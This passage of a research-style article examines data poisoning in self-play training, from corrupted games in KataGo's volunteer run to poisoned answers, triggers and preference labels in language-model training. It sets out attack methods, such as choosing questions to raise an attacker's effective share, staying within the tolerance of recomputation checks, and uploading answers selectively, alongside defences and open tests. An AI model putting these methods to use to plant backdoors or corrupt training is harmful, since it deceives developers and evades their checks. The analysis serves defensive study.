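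A controlled comparison would distinguish the two causes better than a series of corrections. The developers could train several copies of one saved network. If the copies differ only in how often they reuse each position, and heavy reuse makes the network weaker, the cause is overfitting. If the copies differ only in whether their data include games from a suspected source, any consistent difference is due to those games. A fair test would replace the excluded games with the same number from other sources.

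One proposal was to go back to the last good network and refill the training window with games from the corrected program, which would have removed most bad data whatever its origin. The developers decided against this and planned instead to separate test and training data properly and to train each new network only after volunteers had contributed between 100,000 and 500,000 new games. This was reasonable if overfitting was the main cause, but if the data had been corrupt, the network trained on them would have kept generating new games.

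### Bad data from honest volunteers

In June 2025, *About This Run*, the information page for KataGo's public training run, announced version 1.16.2 and urged volunteers using version 1.16.0 to upgrade. The older version could sometimes produce "nonfinite values", numerical errors such as infinity, and these could bias the training data. It could also crash on large boards or with extreme values of komi.

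This fault could in principle have affected every volunteer. Less than three weeks earlier, the project had stopped accepting games from any version before 1.16.0 so that all new data would have the same format. When all volunteers must use a recent version, a fault in the current one can appear in everyone's games at once. Excluding a suspicious account would not have helped, and comparing contributors' games might not have revealed the problem. KataGo's announcement gives no estimate of how many games the fault affected.

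In the Go forum thread *KataGo Distributed Training and new networks*, ez4u and And discussed an earlier release, version 1.8.2, that corrected a different kind of fault. According to the release notes, the developers believed a problem in previous versions had been limiting the variety of self-play games. Every affected game was genuine and had a correct result, so a check for false records would not have flagged any of them. The developers expected the correction to improve long-term learning as volunteers upgraded, particularly on small boards.

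### How much one contributor supplies

Honest faults tend to spread across many accounts, whereas a deliberate attack would probably come from a few. In KataGo's statistics for the start of April 2026, the largest account's share was 11% of all games and 31% of the latest week's, and the five largest accounts together had supplied 37% of all games since 2020.

An account's share of the games can change quickly. A later version of KataGo's *About This Run* from the same month lists a different account as the week's most active, with 188,092 of 314,152 games, or 60%. That account had contributed only 2% of the games since the run began. The account that had supplied 31% earlier in the month added no games between the two versions of the page.

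An account's influence at a given moment depends on its share of the replay window. KataGo's default formula, which Tseng and colleagues give, would put the window at about 91 million positions for a run of this size. The newly active account added 17 million positions between the two versions of the page, so if the run uses the default formula, the account had supplied at least 19% of the window by the second version. To reach 60%, it would have to keep up its pace until the older games had dropped out, which would take about five weeks at that week's volume.

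These figures measure exposure and are not evidence of misconduct. The run depends on people who contribute on this scale, but the number of games needed would not be an obstacle to a dishonest contributor. A share of 0.08% would have been 4,300 games between December 2022 and May 2023, and the most active account uploaded more than 40 times that many in one week. Even the fifteenth most active account that week supplied 976 games, or 0.3% of the total, which is about the share Wu used to teach KataGo about rings.

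A contributor who has uploaded few games can also have a large effect on the run by supplying the network used for self-play. In April 2026, the project began using a large network that a volunteer researcher and a sponsoring company had trained, along with the additional training data behind it. The volunteers' computers use the project's current network to choose moves, so a hidden flaw in that network could affect games from every account. There is no indication of any such flaw.

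### Checks on uploaded games

KataGo requires contributors to register with a verified email address. It publishes the username with each game, sets a minimum program version, and asks volunteers to report unusual-looking games so that the project can avoid training on bad data. These measures help to catch honest mistakes and trace bad games to their source. They do less to stop a deliberate attack, because one person can hold several email addresses and contributors may compile the program themselves from its public code. A reviewer would also struggle to recognise a false game, since strong programs often play moves that look strange.

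A stronger check would be for the project to repeat some of the computation. It could pick uploaded games at random, run the search again on some of their positions with the same network, and compare the search probabilities. It could also confirm that the recorded result follows from the final position. If the project checks each game with probability $f$ and always recognises a false one, the chance that $n$ false games all escape is

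$$P(\text{all escape}) = (1-f)^n$$

If the project checked one game in 1,000, a contributor who uploaded 250 false games in a week would have a 78% chance of escaping detection that week. After 4,300 false games, the chance would be about 1%. At the volume of April 2026, the project would check about 300 games a week. The real detection rate would be lower because search involves some randomness and different computers give slightly different results. The project would therefore have to tolerate small discrepancies, and an attacker could try to stay within them.

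Repeating the computation can't detect a contributor who plays honest games but uploads only some of them. Suppose White wins half the games from a certain opening, and the contributor throws away half of White's losses. White then appears to win 67% of the time, although every uploaded game is genuine. The project could notice this by comparing results between accounts, and about 70 games from that opening would usually be enough to tell 67% from 50%. It could also have the server number each game in advance and look for missing ones. But volunteers often switch off their computers mid-game, so missing games would be suspicious only if their results followed a pattern.

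## Language models trained on answers they or their peers generate

Developers now train language models in loops that resemble self-play. One copy of a model writes a task or an attack, another copy responds, and a checking program or a judge model assigns the reward. In some projects, several participants share the answers their models train on, much as KataGo's volunteers upload games. In one experiment with four participants, one dishonest participant corrupted the models of the other three within a few dozen training steps.

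### What corresponds to a game

In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a single language model writes small programming tasks and then solves them. Before a task enters training, a computer runs the program to confirm that it works, passes a safety check and always gives the same output. The model sees some of its earlier tasks as examples when it writes new ones. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) cites other self-play systems for formally verified programs, search agents and long documents.

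Self-play can also be a contest. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had one model play both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful or innocent request, the defender replies, and a judge model scores the exchange. The attacker wins if it gets a harmful reply or if the defender refuses an innocent request. In models that already had safety training, the self-play training reduced the success rate of attacks by up to 95%.

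The researchers also proved a guarantee for a simplified version of the game. The judge gives each reply a score $r$ between −1 and +1, and a plain refusal scores 0. The defender can therefore always secure 0 by refusing everything. At a Nash equilibrium, no request $y_A$ can push the score of the defender's policy $\pi_D^*$ below that:

$$r\big(y_A, \pi_D^*(y_A)\big) \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } y_A$$

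The guarantee depends on the judge's accuracy. If someone planted a backdoor that made the judge score harmful replies as safe whenever a trigger appeared, the defender could satisfy the theorem and still give those replies. Training is also unlikely to reach an exact equilibrium.

As in board-game self-play, the model generates its own training data and improves along with its opponent, so the feedback model could apply here too. But there are several differences:

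- The rules of Go determine who won. A language model depends on a checker or judge, and a checker for mathematics often looks only at the final answer.
- AlphaZero's search gives the policy a separate target for each move, and may refute a bad one. These language models learn from a reward for the whole answer, without tree search.
- AlphaZero starts with random parameters. A language model has already learned from a huge collection of text, which may itself contain corrupted documents.
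- Liu and colleagues use each batch of replies immediately for training instead of keeping it in a replay window.

The copy that sets tasks can also help the solver rather than oppose it. *CompassPlay* (2026) rewards it for tasks that move the solver's parameters in a useful direction. In experiments with Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs, the task-setter sometimes learned to copy the example tasks in its instructions. A corrupted example might be copied into many new tasks in the same way, but *CompassPlay* did not test this.

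### One reward for every word

Many of these systems use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close relative of it. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and a checker gives answer $i$ a reward $r_i$, usually 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The answer's advantage is

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu_r}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\mu_r$ is the mean reward in the group and $\sigma_r$ the standard deviation. If four of eight answers are correct, both are 0.5, so each correct answer gets +1 and each wrong one −1. Training then makes every word of the correct answers more likely and every word of the wrong ones less likely.

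Suppose one of the four correct answers begins with an irrelevant phrase. The checker ignores the phrase, so the answer still gets +1, and training reinforces the phrase along with the correct reasoning. If the phrase occurred equally often in correct and wrong answers, the reinforcement from correct answers and the discouragement from wrong ones would roughly cancel.

When a fraction $p$ of the answers is correct, each correct answer has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. This is 2.6 if one answer in eight is correct, and it approaches zero as nearly all of them become correct. If the corrupted answers are the only correct ones and make up a fraction $c$ of the group, their combined effect is proportional to

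$$c\,\sqrt{\frac{1-c}{c}} = \sqrt{c\,(1-c)}$$

The effect is largest when half the answers in a group are corrupted, and it is still 80% as large when one fifth are. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, reached the same conclusion by plotting the size of the effect for groups of 12 to 32 answers.

A model training alone would almost never produce the irrelevant phrase, so training would have almost no chance to reinforce it. When participants share answers, the phrase can come from another participant, and the training procedure treats it as if the model had produced it.

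### One dishonest participant in four

Blagoev and colleagues tested this in decentralised training, where each participant keeps its own copy of the model and receives everyone's answers as plain text. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 (2025), for example, was trained with decentralised reinforcement learning. Two of the three researchers in the Blagoev study work at least partly at Gensyn, a company that develops its own decentralised training system.

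In the main experiments, four participants, one of them dishonest, trained Qwen models with 1.5 billion parameters. At each step they trained on 32 questions with 12 answers each, and the dishonest participant supplied 25% of the answers. The questions were school mathematics problems, solved in words or by writing a program. Each experiment ran for 100 steps and was repeated with five random seeds, alongside a control run without an attacker.

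The four attacks taught different unwanted behaviours. The token check and the judge model are the two defences that the researchers tested.

| Unwanted behaviour | Effect on the honest models | Token check | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant phrase | In almost 100% of answers after about 40 steps | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| The false sum 2 + 2 = 5 | About 90% success | Did not stop it | Models unlearned it after about 50 steps |
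| Use of the attacker's software library | Over 50% success | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| Needlessly long answers | Length more than doubled | Did not stop it | Did not stop it |

Because of the false sum, the honest models gave far fewer correct answers than usual on test questions that naturally involve adding or multiplying 2 and 2.

The attacks worked quickly but used a lot of corrupted data. The paper reports success rates above 60% within 20 steps. Gensyn's blog post *Hail to the Thief* overstates this result, claiming near-complete spread in that time. With three corrupted answers per question, the honest models had trained on about 3,840 corrupted answers by step 40.

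The effect of reducing the share of dishonest participants depended on who chose the questions. When everyone answered the same questions, the irrelevant phrase did not spread if that share was very low. When each participant chose its own questions and supplied all the answers to them, the false sum spread almost as well at lower shares as at 25%.

The advantage formula helps explain the difference. Suppose that 3 of 12 answers come from the attacker and are always correct. If the honest participants get 40% of their answers right, 55% of the group's answers are correct and each corrupted answer has an advantage of about 0.9. If they get 90% right, that advantage falls to about 0.3. An attacker who supplies the whole group can include wrong answers on purpose, which keeps the advantage of the corrupted answers high however accurate the other models become. It can also choose questions where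 the unwanted behaviour fits, such as those that need 2 + 2, which gives it a high local share. Most attacks also took longer against a model with 3 billion parameters, which is consistent with the formula if that model was more accurate.

The attacker took part in all 100 steps, so these results do not show how long the behaviour would have lasted after the corrupted answers stopped. The models unlearned the false sum, which hints that the behaviour can fade. But the judge model was changing the rewards at the time, so the models were not recovering through ordinary training alone.

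### Checking answers from untrusted computers

The token check works if all participants have the same model. Each participant runs the answers it receives through its own copy and rejects any that contain a token (a word or part of a word) outside the 50 most likely at that point. This takes little compute because the model only has to read the answer, not write it. The check catches an odd phrase but can miss the false sum "2 + 2 = 5", because the model gives "5" a high enough probability after "2 + 2 =" to pass. According to Gensyn's post, the check detects the false sum roughly 20% of the time.

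The other defence was a judge model with 14 billion parameters, which wrote a short criticism of each answer before accepting or rejecting it. In a separate test, it accepted only 1.5% of the answers with false sums and 3.8% of those with the irrelevant phrase, but it also rejected about a quarter of the correct, honest answers. Without the written criticism, it accepted 95% of the honest answers, but also 86% of those with the phrase. A larger judge with 32 billion parameters was better on honest answers and false sums, but accepted 37% of the answers with the phrase. The judge's effect on the code attack is uncertain, because the paper reports that it stopped the attack completely, whereas Gensyn's post states that the defence was not successful on code.

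The false sum spread at first even though the judge caught nearly every instance. One reason may be that honest models rarely answer correctly early in training. If a corrupted answer is the only one of 12 to get a reward, its advantage is 3.3.

Blagoev and colleagues also let the models judge incoming answers themselves. This failed because the models received no reward for spotting corrupted answers and ended up accepting all of them. A self-play system that uses the same model as player and judge could have a similar problem.

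A stricter method is to recompute the answer exactly and compare the two, which any participant can do if the model and random seed are known and the software gives identical results on every computer. Blagoev and colleagues suggest this but did not implement it. They cite Verde (Arun and colleagues, 2025), a system that verifies machine-learning computations through a referee. Recomputation is difficult when participants use different models, because the verifier would need a copy of each one.

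Recomputation might also miss the attack with long answers. The attacker generated 80 answers per question with the trained model and submitted the longest of those with the highest reward. The model did produce every submitted answer, so recomputing them would reveal nothing wrong. A Go volunteer who plays honestly but uploads only some of the games poses the same problem. Assigning the random seeds in advance would probably help, because a participant could no longer choose among many attempts.

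### Why 250 documents were enough

Older experiments mostly measured poison as a share of the training data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes earlier research in which corrupting 0.1% of a language model's pretraining data, the large text collection it learns from first, caused three of four unwanted behaviours to persist through later safety training. Another study found that corrupting 0.5% of the safety training data had harmful effects.

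Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, then tested whether the share of corrupted data was the right measure in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 corrupted documents to the training text. Each corrupted document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. They used three random seeds for every combination of model size, amount of clean text and number of corrupted documents.

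Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. When each model had the standard amount of training text for its size, the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. A 0.1% share of the largest model's text would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length.

If the share of poisoned text determined the effect, the 13-billion-parameter model should have been much less affected than the smallest one, because it trained on over 20 times as much clean text. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which could have hidden the effect of dilution, but the attack worked about equally well when the researchers trained the two smaller models on half and double the standard amount of text.

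The local share could explain this simply. For a trigger that never occurs in clean text, it stays at 100% however much clean text there is, so only the number of corrupted examples matters. In another experiment, the trigger made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. Success again depended on the number of corrupted examples, for shares between 0.1% and 5%, but the attack required more corrupted examples when many came in the same batch. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive training steps on corrupted data. If so, corrupted games spread over many batches would affect a Go program more than the same number concentrated in a few.

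This is good evidence that the number of corrupted documents matters more than their share for a simple trigger in pretraining. It is weaker evidence about self-play, because the pretraining documents were fixed and producing gibberish is easy to learn. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text, the language switch slowly became less reliable, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed in the corrupted examples. Self-play games without the trigger might weaken a backdoor in the same way.

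Reinforcement learning gave a similar result. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *Backdoors in RLVR* that about 200 corrupted examples, around 2% of the data, raised the rate of harmful answers when a trigger was present to 60–76%, compared with 11–26% after clean training. They also found that changing the amount of clean data made little difference.

### When the share matters again

Poisoned preference data seem to follow a different rule. Developers often train a model on pairs of answers, with a label on the one people prefer. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies an attacker who reverses some of these labels to make the model adopt a chosen policy. The paper uses a simplified learner with fixed features, like the learners in several of the proofs about recorded games.

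In this setting, reversing a label always shifts the gradient of the training loss by the same amount, whatever the model has learned so far. The length of each shift is at most $2\beta$, where $\beta$ is a constant of the training method. If $g^\dagger$ is the gradient of the clean loss at the attacker's target policy, the reversed labels have to cancel it, so their number $|\mathcal F|$ must satisfy

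$$|\mathcal F| \;\ge\; \frac{\lVert g^\dagger \rVert}{2\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and a gradient of length 10, the attacker has to reverse at least 50 labels. The loss is a sum over all comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons of the same kind would make the gradient about ten times as long and raise the minimum to about 500, leaving the required share the same. Yang and colleagues also cite a 2025 analysis by Nika and colleagues, in which the number of false comparisons an attacker must add grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset.

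These findings are compatible with the 250-document result. To change a model's general preferences, an attacker has to outweigh the clean comparisons, but no clean examples contain a new trigger, so there are none to outweigh. An attacker who can only reverse existing labels can't introduce such a trigger, because they can't add or edit comparisons.

The bound is a minimum, so that many reversals may not be enough. Whether any set of reversals can produce the target policy depends on which comparisons the data contain, and deciding this is NP-hard in general.

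### Corrupted reasoning as practice

Corrupted text can also make a model more reliable if the reward remains correct. In *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues, 2026), one model plays two roles. A "polluter" replaces about 10% of a correct solution with a plausible mistake, and an "agent" has to continue from there and reach the right answer. The agent gets a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and the polluter gets the opposite.

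At first, the agent almost never recovered. When every answer in a group is wrong, all the rewards are equal and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing. The researchers therefore also trained the agent to imitate short corrections that the same model wrote after seeing both the correct and the corrupted passage.

The tests used four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and mathematics problems that the models could reliably solve without interference. GPT-5, a different model, supplied the mistakes in the test. Before training, the models reached the right answer in 12–15% of the corrupted solutions. Self-play alone raised this to 34–44%, and self-play with the corrections raised it to 96–99%, averaged over three training runs. Accuracy on ordinary problems also improved.

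This resembles KataGo's training on ring positions, where the situations were unusual but the results were true. The mistakes were in the text the model had to continue and never earned a false reward, so this does not test data poisoning. A model trained this way might notice an error such as 2 + 2 = 5 in a shared answer. But rewarding only the final answer would not teach it to reject an irrelevant phrase in an otherwise correct solution.

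### The missing test of a complete loop

A brief search found no experiment that deliberately poisons a language-model self-play loop and compares it with a clean one. The nearest study, *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), tests agents that write down lessons from past tasks and reuse them. The attacker can only add tasks for the agent to practise on. A basic version of the attack succeeded 28.8% of the time on average and failed completely in three of eight settings. A more elaborate version reportedly succeeded much more often. The attack corrupts the agent's stored instructions rather than the model's parameters, so the experiment does not show whether the corruption would survive repeated retraining.

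A small change to Blagoev and colleagues' setup could answer part of this question. Once the unwanted behaviour had spread, the researchers could remove the dishonest participant and let the honest ones keep training on each other's answers. How quickly the behaviour then faded, if it did, would directly measure how much corruption survives each round. The same test for self-play proper would need a system such as *Absolute Zero*, with corrupted tasks in only a few early rounds and several clean runs for comparison.
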